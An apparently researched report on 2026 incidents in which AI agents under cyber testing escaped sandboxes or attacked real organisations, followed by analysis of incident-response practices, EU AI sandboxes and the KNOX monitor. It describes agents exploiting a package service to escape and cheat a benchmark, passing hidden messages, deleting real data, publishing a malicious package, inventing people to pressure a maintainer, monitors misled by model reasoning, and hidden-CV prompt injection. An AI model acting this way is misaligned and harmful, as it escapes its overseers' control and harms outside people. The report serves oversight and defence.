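A mock shop protects real customers only if the agent inside it cannot reach them. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google attacked real companies or people during tests. Meta's case became public in August through CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and Google's in September through The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts, as has UK AISI, whose own test went wrong in July.

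In most of these cases, testers had told a model to attack something and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what it could do. The causes differed, and not all of the cases were escapes. OpenAI's models found a way out of an environment meant to hold them. Anthropic's models used an internet connection left open by mistake. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests.

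### Models that found a way out

In July, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to test how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in a sandbox separate from the internet and the company's infrastructure. But they shared a service that supplied software packages, and since May agents had been using that service to leave one another messages.

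On 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks, so the attack began as an attempt to cheat on the benchmark. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to a computing cluster. They had also used exposed credentials belonging to customers of other services. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) notes that the incident affected more organisations than OpenAI first reported.

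Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July, connected the two the next day and told Hugging Face.

OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the package service, and the next day OpenAI discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. The company took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. On 8 July, the agents got out through a different flaw.

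METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published a 91-page independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the missed warnings fall outside that week, so the public account of them comes mainly from OpenAI.

OpenAI's plan includes tighter network limits, regular automated security tests, monitoring of models' written reasoning and a centralised incident response. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the tighter security will slow OpenAI's research. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced its credentials. It found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

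A smaller escape followed on 20 September. Zinner (2026) describes it in *What Would It Take to Restart?*, based on OpenAI's incident report. A research model in a training sandbox had to identify the author of a blog post. It got around the block on internet access, gave its clues to a public chatbot, and asked the chatbot how to search the web and how to find another way out.

### A test network left open by mistake

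OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began the search on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. In August, the company found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

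All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In fact the machines were online, and neither company knew. The exercises ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, so the isolation protected Anthropic but not outsiders:

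- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted some records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
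- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed anything.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as part of the simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. It had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points with edited evidence, and clearer signs that the target was real made little difference to the model's behaviour. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames Claude's biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection, though it still believes that proper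 isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

Newer models took severely harmful actions less often in a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took such an action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The lower figure is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

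OpenAI (2026) reports a similar accident in an exercise run by Irregular, in which one of its models broke into a real website whose address matched the fictional target's. When several developers rely on the same testing company, one wrong setting can connect all of their models to the internet.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that after the incidents the company paused its cyber tests and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It also set conditions for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. These organisations should confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and have the model try to break out under close supervision. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims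 about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

### Internet access allowed on purpose

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models, none of which escaped its sandbox. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the agents could use the internet to download tools, as a human attacker would.

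In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several attempts came close and that vigilant people stopped them.

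This activity began on 25 July. The runs had no live monitoring, but on 28 July the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff shut down every run within an hour.

The institute's explanation cites its own choices as well as the model's persistence. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The prompt named the networks the agent could attack but did not explain what it was allowed to do on the internet. UK AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It had taken the risk of escapes seriously, and in March, according to a summary on its blog, it released SandboxEscapeBench, a test of whether agents can break out of a sandbox.

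The incidents seem unlikely to have been a stunt to show off powerful new models, though some commentators wondered whether they were, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI knew it was involved, and UK AISI doesn't sell models.

### Ten practices from three US agencies

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) adds that unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards are a particular concern.

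In a control incident, agents significantly breach their operator's explicit or implicit limits without anyone, even an adversary, having told them to. A shop has probably had one if its refund agent starts sending money that nobody asked it to send, whereas a thief's email that tricks the agent into paying out is an ordinary security incident. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

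Under these definitions, an OpenAI agent's failed attempt to reach the internet in early May looks like a near-miss. The takeover of the package service in late June was already a control incident, because the definition does not require harm to anyone outside. Classifying it that way would have given OpenAI a formal reason to act almost two weeks before the agents got out.

| Stage | Practices | A failure in 2026 that they address |
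|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff | OpenAI's agents shared credentials for the package service |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors | UK AISI had no monitor watching its runs live |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down undesired activity | OpenAI let a run continue after the alert of 27 June |
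| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | OpenAI resumed tests on 7 July, and agents got out on 8 July |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | Anthropic's first victims learned of the attacks only in late July |

The first practice has the most technical detail. Operators should use machines once and discard them, restrict communication between agents, and expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. They should also attack their own controls before relying on them. Under the second, they should run drills and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

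The fourth practice matters more than it may seem. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, they also classified the target as simulated.

Under the second practice, organisations should also score the severity of incidents, but the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. Until there is a common scale, companies may rate the same kind of incident differently.

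### The three sets of rules side by side

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. It covers tests of AI hacking skills and of AI meant for cyber defence, but not live systems. It focuses on tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which someone has reduced the model's safeguards. It is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, though a shop testing a mock refund agent might also benefit from the advice.

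UK AISI's rules apply only to its own work. After the July incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised that, before resuming them, it would tighten control of internet access, add live monitoring, and review how it designs evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the changes were in place and that most testing could resume. The National Cyber Security Centre had helped with the work.

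| Subject | US agencies | Australia | UK AISI | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | A strict list of permitted addresses where possible, through a monitored gateway | Work out beforehand how agents could misuse it | Justify any internet access, and restrict it | Try to connect from inside |
| Permissions | Only what the task needs | Limited, with short-lived credentials | Not among the three changes | Inspect the credentials and try to exceed them |
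| Monitoring | Watch for unexpected activity, and test the monitors | Plan for monitoring and human oversight | Watch live, and flag or block actions outside the scope | Stage a harmless breach and time the response |
| Stopping a test | Build ways to end activity quickly | Test the emergency shutdown | Block actions as they happen | Watch a drill |
| Task design | State the scope and limits clearly | Do not rely on prompts or model safeguards alone | Check that the task is solvable as intended | Read the prompt and attempt the task |
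| Resuming after an incident | Verify and strengthen containment first | Use the lessons to improve later tests | Complete the three changes first | Review the operator's evidence, if it allows this |

The three agree on most of the basics: an agent should have little access, and the people running it should watch what it does and be able to stop it. The American emphasis on clear instructions is also compatible with the Australian warning about prompts. In UK AISI's simulated exercise with GPT-6 Astra, clearer rules about the internet prevented nearly all the attacks, but anyone running a test thousands of times would still need a barrier that does not depend on the model's cooperation.

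An outsider with access could check the network limits, credentials and shutdown much as SandboxEval checked for careless settings. Judgments are harder to verify. For example, an inspector would need to understand a particular test to tell whether UK AISI had a good reason to allow internet access in it. These requirements also lack numbers, such as how many seconds a shutdown may take, so two laboratories could both follow them and differ greatly in how well they contain an agent.

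Zinner asks whether the company that lost control should be the only one to decide when it is safe to try again. OpenAI's restart on 7 July is a good reason to involve someone else. An outside reviewer might also have missed the then-unknown second flaw, but would probably have asked why agents that had taken over a service were getting access to a repaired version of it two days later. The second American practice recommends partnering with independent auditors and evaluators, but operators can ignore it.

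In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI says it hopes shared practices will later inform formal technical standards, but it is not seeking to make them mandatory.

### Whether tests need the internet

UK AISI allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and developers who rely on an offline score that is too low might build weaker safeguards than they need. An offline environment may also look more artificial, which could make a model more likely to recognise that it is being tested.

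The main argument against allowing internet access during tests is that it can harm people outside them. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and testers can't undo a theft of someone's data. Internet access can also make test scores misleading. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face to look for solutions, so a high score from those runs would have been weak evidence of how well they could solve the tasks themselves.

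One compromise is to keep copies of the necessary tools on an internal server, as OpenAI did with its package service. The agents escaped through that service, but they needed a previously unknown flaw to do it, while UK AISI's agents had an open connection from the start. An internal server is therefore still a risk, but a much smaller one than an open connection.

The dispute has since narrowed. Anthropic now asks outside testers to work offline by default. It makes exceptions for unreleased models if it can work out with the tester a reliable way to detect when the model leaves its scope and stop the run. UK AISI still wants realistic tests but no longer treats internet access as the default. The remaining dispute is over how strong the reason for an exception must be.

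A high bar for giving tests internet access seems right. If a test runs offline, the tester can report that the score may be too low, and readers can allow for that. Testers can also add simulated people and websites to the mock network, though these take time to build and will never be as varied as the real ones.

### Whether the rules help the victims

In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the American practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The practices ask operators to accept outside reports and to coordinate with affected parties. But the agencies wrote them for operators, who can warn people only after discovering what their agents have done.

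The incidents give the complaint some support. Anthropic's first victims did not know that anyone had broken in, and the company was still trying to reach one of the victims a week after it found the attacks. Hugging Face had to repair its systems after a test it had no part in. None of the ten practices covers who should pay for such repairs. NIST plans further work on the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users, a list that leaves out people who never used the model.

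### Reporting deadlines and the European inquiries

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice allows up to five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

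These deadlines help only after someone has noticed the incident, which was often the slowest part in 2026.

| Incident | Unauthorised activity began | Operator noticed | Affected parties heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 July | 19 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April for the earliest | 23 to 24 July | From 27 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By September |
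| UK AISI | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August for GitHub, which hosted the project |

A 72-hour deadline would have done little for the victims of the January attack, since Anthropic took about seven months to find it. Rules that require live monitoring would probably help more than a shorter deadline.

The definitions may also leave out many test incidents. As enacted, the California law mostly covers death, injury and harm from catastrophic risks. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the attack. UK AISI is not a developer, so a similar law would probably not apply to its tests.

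By mid-October, the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development work on a model before it reaches the market, so some lawyers think the Commission has no power over this kind of testing. The exclusion fits OpenAI's unreleased research model well, but would fit a model already on sale much less well. It also does not apply to testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test met that description once the agents entered a real company's systems. The companies could answer that they had meant the tests to stay sealed,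 and that an accidental escape does not count as real-world testing. If the companies are right, their victims would have to rely on older laws, such as those against breaking into computers, which legislators wrote with human intruders in mind.

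## Regulatory sandboxes in European law

European law also provides for tests that a regulator supervises from the start. In a regulatory sandbox under the AI Act, a company agrees a plan with a national authority before its AI system goes on the market, and later receives an official report on the results. The sandbox may include an isolated test environment, but may also consist mostly of legal advice.

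*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea to the United Kingdom, where the financial regulator introduced a sandbox in 2016 for start-ups whose products did not fit the existing rules. Some financial sandboxes relax the rules during the test. The AI Act's sandboxes generally do not, so companies have less reason to join them.

### What Articles 57 to 59 create

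Article 57 requires every EU member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox. Countries can run one jointly or join an existing one that gives their companies equivalent coverage. The amended text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, also allows the European Commission's AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox for certain systems.

Article 58 requires the Commission to set out the practical details in an implementing act, a further set of binding rules. These rules are meant to prevent each country from inventing its own procedure and to give participation the same legal effect across the EU.

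Article 59 lets participants developing certain systems in the public interest reuse personal data collected for another purpose, under strict conditions. Experts consulted for CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026) worry that companies could treat this as a loophole. They want authorities to record which alternatives, such as synthetic data, a company tried first and why those were not good enough.

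### One firm's route through a sandbox

Suppose a ten-person firm has built a hiring assistant on a rented language model. The assistant ranks candidates by comparing their CVs with the job description. The AI Act classes systems that filter job applicants as high-risk. The assistant is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because a candidate can hide a line of white text in their CV that instructs the model to rank them first.

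A firm applies to its national authority to join a sandbox. Spain's first call drew 44 applications for high-risk systems and accepted 12, including a tool that checks candidates' applications against job requirements. Innovation or technical complexity counted for 20 percent of an applicant's score. Small firms have priority under the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*, the draft rules would also let them take part for free and allow authorities to recover costs from larger companies. Sandboxes are poorly suited to early prototypes, so a firm should enter with a nearly finished product.

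Next, the firm and the authority agree on a sandbox plan. If the firm wants to test the assistant on real candidates, the plan has to cover that. CVs contain personal data, so the data protection authority also takes part in the supervision.

A good plan for this product would state how many CVs with hidden instructions the testers will submit, whether they may adapt their attacks, and what counts as a success. Article 57 doesn't require these details. EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that coordinates pilot sandboxes, distinguishes sandboxes that offer only legal and procedural oversight from those that add structured technical testing (reported in Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*). The firm could therefore complete a sandbox without anyone attacking its product.

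During the tests, the authority explains what the Act requires and helps the firm look for risks. If the assistant turns out to rank older candidates lower for no good reason, the firm has to reduce that risk to their fundamental rights. If the firm can't, the authority can suspend the tests or end the firm's participation, and has to tell the AI Office if it does either.

At the end of a firm's time in the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons learned. If the firm asks, it also gets written proof of the activities it completed successfully. The Commission can read the exit report only with the firm's agreement, and the public can read it only if both the firm and the authority agree. Authorities must, however, publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or at least abstracts.

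### What the firm gains

| Subject | What the sandbox gives the firm | What it does not give |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirements | Guidance on how to meet them | An exemption from the Act |
| Fines under the AI Act | Protection, if the firm keeps to the plan and the terms and follows the guidance in good faith | Protection if it ignores them |
| Fines under other laws | Protection, if the responsible authority helped supervise the system and gave guidance | Protection from authorities that were not involved |
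| Harm to other people | Supervision that may prevent it | Protection from lawsuits |
| Evidence of compliance | An exit report and written proof | A certificate or a presumption of conformity |

The Act doesn't specify whether all its rules apply during the sandbox. Ahern thinks the relevant ones do, partly because Article 57 protects participants from fines without ruling out that they broke the law. If the assistant leaked candidates' data during a live test, the candidates could still sue. Ahern suggests requiring participants to carry insurance for such harm.

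Market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, must take the exit report "positively into account", as must notified bodies, the independent organisations that carry out conformity assessments for some products. Both should use it to speed up an assessment "to a reasonable extent". The Act lets the maker of a hiring tool do its own conformity assessment, so this firm would mostly use the report as evidence if an authority questioned its work.

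A harmonised standard would help the firm more than an exit report. It is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the Commission's request to support a particular law. If a high-risk system conforms to it, authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Under this "presumption of conformity", an authority that doubted the assistant's security would have to show what was wrong with it. With only an exit report, the firm would still have to show that the assistant met the requirements.

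The harmonised standards for the AI Act, including the cybersecurity standard that CEN and CENELEC are writing, were still unfinished when Buscemi and colleagues wrote in 2026. Sandbox authorities therefore have to interpret the Act without them. Ahern warns that their interpretations could conflict with the finished standards. The Czech Republic may have reduced this risk by assigning its national standards agency to create its sandbox.

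### The state of the sandboxes in December 2026

Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to get a sandbox running. In June, the Council of the EU gave final approval to a law, often called the AI omnibus, that simplifies the AI rules (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amended Article 57 moves the deadline to 2 August 2027.

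Spain is the clearest example of a member state with a working sandbox, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (April 2026) described it as apparently the most advanced. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and by that December its AI agency had used the experience to publish guidelines for other companies.

Ahern's June 2025 survey of public plans is fuller but older. Spain had the only sandbox in operation. Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were preparing theirs, and Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had announced plans. Another 16 countries had published no detailed plans, and the survey's lists leave out Greece. Some of these countries have probably made progress since, and pilots have started in the Netherlands and elsewhere.

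The Commission published a draft of the implementing act on 2 December 2025 and consulted on it into January. Buscemi and colleagues, writing no earlier than late July 2026, still called it a draft. Countries that wanted to be ready early therefore had to design their sandboxes before the common rules were final.

On 4 December 2026, the Council also adopted a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general, which the Commission had proposed in September. In it, the Council sets out common principles, asks countries to keep paperwork low and says that sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific rules, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls the Commission's proposal a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

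The recommendation is not binding, and Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, describes the proposal as a framework for areas that EU law does not yet cover. The AI Act already sets rules for AI sandboxes, so the recommendation should not be read as a new exemption for the hiring firm.

### Testing for two laws at once

If the firm sells its assistant as software, it may also have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that generally applies from December 2027. The law sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include many kinds of hardware and software. These requirements cover secure design and how manufacturers handle vulnerabilities after the sale. The AI Act separately requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity.

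Member states may set up sandboxes for the Cyber Resilience Act but don't have to. Makers of products that are also high-risk AI systems can use the AI Act's sandboxes instead. In *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes’ ecosystem*, Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025) propose that countries test for compliance with both laws in one place. The AI authority would handle risk classification and transparency, the cybersecurity authority would guide the vulnerability assessment, and the data protection authority would check the use of personal data. The three authorities would agree in advance which of them leads.

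This would suit the hiring assistant. Testing it on CVs that contain hidden instructions could provide evidence under both laws, and the firm could practise dealing with a researcher who reports a new way to fool the model. The firm would also be less likely to redesign the product for one regulator and then again for another.

The disadvantage is that more authorities have to agree. Ahern notes that such coordination has been difficult in financial sandboxes. CybeRights Center's experts suggest giving each authority a named contact and involving it only when the case requires it. They also describe a national pilot that brought together telecommunications, data protection and innovation authorities, and found it most useful for showing where the rules overlapped or conflicted. A joint sandbox might therefore be worthwhile for regulators even when it is slow for the company.

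Ciarravano and Seferi add in *Cybersecurity Of and Through Regulatory Sandboxes* that the sandbox itself needs protection. An authority may hold trade secrets, security assessments and details of unpatched vulnerabilities from several companies at once. They propose matching the protection to the kind of help the sandbox offers. Legal advice mainly requires secure document handling, simulated testing also requires a secure environment, and testing in real conditions requires safeguards for the people it might affect.

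The draft implementing act covers some of this. Authorities must keep secure records, but the sandbox plan must include safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents only when "considered necessary and appropriate". Almost any live test of an agent would seem to need an incident procedure. Ciarravano and Seferi also point out that there is no established way to check whether the authority's own security is good enough.

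### The Configurator and its shared format

Even when sandboxes run technical tests, their results may be hard to compare. One country might use a commercial tool that gives a score out of 100, while another records a list of failed attacks. The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator is free, open-source software meant to put such results into a common form. Buscemi and colleagues in Luxembourg derived eleven requirements for it from the Act, talks with authorities and other European initiatives, and their experience in a pilot.

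| Requirement | What it would mean for the hiring assistant | Status by the team's own account |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Custom tests | Testers choose tests that suit a hiring product | Built, but not used in the pilot |
| 2. Support for outside tools | A bias test and a jailbreak test can come from different makers | Partly used in the pilot |
| 3. Views for different roles | Lawyers and engineers see the same results in different forms | Partly used in the pilot |
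| 4. Open-source core | Anyone can inspect the testing software | Built, but not used in the pilot |
| 5. Plug-ins | A specialist can add a test for hidden text in CVs | Built, but not used in the pilot |
| 6. Deployment anywhere | Candidates' data can stay on the firm's computers | Built, but not used in the pilot |
| 7. Access by role | The firm cannot read the authority's internal discussions | Built, but not used in the pilot |
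| 8. Automatic reports | The authority and the public get different versions | Partly used in the pilot |
| 9. Tamper-evident log | The authority can tell whether anyone altered a result | Partial |
| 10. Shared data model and storage | Results from every tool go into one format | Partial |
| 11. Security | Outsiders cannot steal the test data or change the findings | Partial |

To use the Configurator, the firm fills in a questionnaire about its product. A language model turns the answers into a standard profile, which the user can correct, because the model sometimes gets the sector wrong or leaves out groups the product affects. A tester then picks from a catalogue of ten tests. Some are for language models and cover topics such as bias, jailbreaks and the safety of agents, while others are for older kinds of machine learning.

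The firm has a reason to avoid tests it expects to fail. The authority can therefore require a minimum set, and the final report lists the tests that the firm and the tester chose. A reader who knows the catalogue can see what they left out. The team has not yet decided who should make the final choice of tests.

The shared data model makes the results compatible. It extends an existing industry format for software measurements with fields for the AI system, datasets, test settings and legal requirements. The same database and report can then include both the output of a bias test and the answers to a governance checklist.

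A common format doesn't make two tests equivalent, though. It can include settings such as the attacker's budget and the rule for counting successes, but someone would still have to require all testers to report them and use comparable values.

The pilot involved an Italian start-up with a language-model assistant that helps companies write data protection assessments. EUSAIR played the part of the authority. The testers ran StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that Buscemi and colleagues describe as testing prompt injection, though it mainly measures resistance to jailbreaks. A "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks worked. The start-up added safeguards, and the results improved in the next run. The findings became an appendix to the official exit report.

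The pilot usefully shows that technical results can reach an exit report, but it is weak evidence about the product's security. The paper gives no attack success rates before or after the change, and the start-up could have tuned its safeguards to the published attacks. The pilot tested only the common format, the dashboard and the reporting. The testers ran the attacks outside the Configurator and imported the results, and the pilot produced no tamper-evident log.

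### KNOX and evidence from hardware

A regulator that receives imported results has to trust whoever ran the tests. It could ask to run the model itself, but the developer may not want to hand over the weights. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) try to solve both problems with hardware similar to the secure enclaves that Hurel and colleagues proposed for audits. The hardware can also sign a statement of what software it ran, which outsiders can check against the manufacturer's certificate.

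KNOX controls an agent as follows:

1. Before the agent reads any outside material, a planning model turns the user's request into an ordered list of expected tool calls.
2. KNOX writes a policy for that one task. It contains the list, the operating-system functions that the tools need, the laws that apply and the conditions for stopping.
3. A monitor compares each action with the policy before it happens, and blocks any action that does not fit.
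4. The monitor records each decision in a chain in which every entry depends on the one before, so removing or changing an entry breaks the chain.
5. The hardware certifies the finished record. Regulators in several countries can check it separately without seeing the model's weights.

Suppose a recruiter asks the hiring assistant to rank ten CVs and save the ranking. If one CV contains a hidden instruction to email the other nine to a stranger, the monitor blocks the email because it is not on the list of planned tool calls. A hidden instruction that is only "rank me first" would be harder to catch, since the assistant might obey it without making any unplanned tool call.

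Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with three open-weight models and simulated versions of 40 services, such as Gmail and Slack. Most checks simply compare an action with the policy, and these made no mistakes in either direction. Checking whether a disclosure of personal data is lawful takes more judgment, so KNOX leaves it to another language model. That check was less reliable:

| Model running the agent | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
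|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

With Gemma, nearly one in five unlawful disclosures was not blocked. The test covered the EU's data protection regulation and the US health privacy law HIPAA, so it provides little evidence about compliance with the AI Act.

In another 100 test cases, an agent or one of its tools attempted a forbidden operating-system function. The monitor alone prevented only 74 percent, because it cannot detect what a tool does internally. Adding limits in the operating system stopped the rest. All these measures added less than 1 percent to the running time, on top of the overhead of the protected hardware, which was below 7 percent in earlier benchmarks.

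KNOX is an isolated test environment that produces evidence for regulators. An AI Act sandbox consists of much more than software, and joining one is voluntary, but the paper calls KNOX the first regulatory sandbox and says that regulations require companies to use one. KNOX is designed for open-weight models. The hiring firm rents its model, so it would need the developer to run the model on suitable hardware.

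Someone with physical access to the machine might defeat the protection, and an attacker might learn secrets by timing its operations. The hardware's signature does not directly prove that the operating-system limits were switched on, and Duddu and colleagues leave that proof for future work.

Under one proposal, regulators could approve an agent only if a monitor blocks less than a certain share of its actions. A low share might mean that the agent resists manipulation, but it might also mean that the testers used weak attacks.

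### Choosing the laxest sandbox

Ahern worries most about "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies choose the country whose authority seems easiest to satisfy. The hiring firm might find that one authority tests its assistant with 20 ordinary CVs, while another hires people to attack it for a month. If both exit reports have the same legal effect, the firm has an obvious reason to choose the first authority. Early movers could also settle into different interpretations of the Act before the common rules are in place.

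Longo and colleagues argue that countries should run joint sandboxes. Fewer schemes would mean fewer differences to exploit, and small countries could share scarce experts. The proposal is reasonable, but Ahern found few encouraging examples of cross-border financial sandboxes and, as of June 2025, no sign that any country planned a joint AI sandbox. Competition between authorities can also be useful if it makes them faster or more helpful.

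The implementing act could do more by making procedures similar and having every country recognise participation in the same way. But recognition without a minimum level of testing would make a lax sandbox more attractive, because its report would count as much as one from a strict authority. For security, the authorities would have to agree at least on which attacks to try and how hard to try them. The draft provisions that Ciarravano and Seferi describe concern records, safeguards and incidents, and leave authorities much freedom.

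### Confidentiality and the incentive to join

Companies may also stay away from sandboxes because they would have to show trade secrets to an authority that deals with their competitors. The AI Act imposes confidentiality duties, and Spain's rules provide for strict and permanent confidentiality for participants. Hardware like that used in KNOX could go further by keeping a model's weights hidden from the authority. This would not help a firm that fears what the tests will reveal, since the authority has to see the results.

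Strict confidentiality also limits what others can learn. If the hiring firm and its authority found an inexpensive way to block hidden text in CVs, other firms would benefit from reading about it, but the firm could keep the exit report private. By contrast, participants in Norway's data protection sandbox get free advice in return for complete openness about the reviews. For security tests, a delay in publication would be sensible, so that the firm could fix a flaw before the authority described it.

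Ahern also doubts that the benefits are large enough to attract companies. A large developer can pay lawyers and private testers, or follow harmonised standards once they exist, without having a regulator observe its work. Small firms have more to gain from free advice, and standards can be expensive for them to apply without expert help. The 44 applications for Spain's 12 places suggest some demand, at least until the standards are available.

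One proposed remedy is to give companies that complete a sandbox a presumption of conformity. This would reduce duplicated work, but companies could use a short, lenient test to make a risky product look safe. Luxembourg plans a compromise in which its sandbox offers some assurance of compliance, but notified bodies still make the formal decision.

For security, a presumption would be premature because the authorities have no agreed test to base it on. A harmonised standard could eventually provide such a test, but a company could then get the presumption by following the standard and would have less reason to enter the sandbox.

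## Singapore's sandbox for testing AI applications

A company that joins Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox gets neither the official report nor the partial protection from fines that the European hiring firm would get from its sandbox. But the organisers want the scheme to provide material for technical testing standards, and they have run versions of it since 2023, so there is some evidence of what it can produce.

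### From a catalogue to real applications

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the technology and media industries, opened a Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox in 2023 with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. *Singapore*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, says the sandbox aimed to establish a baseline of testing methods, including in neglected areas such as human resources and security. A draft catalogue sorted existing tests of language models into five groups: general abilities, abilities in particular fields, safety and trustworthiness, extreme risks, and undesirable uses. Marketing-Interactive reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the project an important step. However, the catalogue did not show organisations such as hospitals which tests suited their own software.

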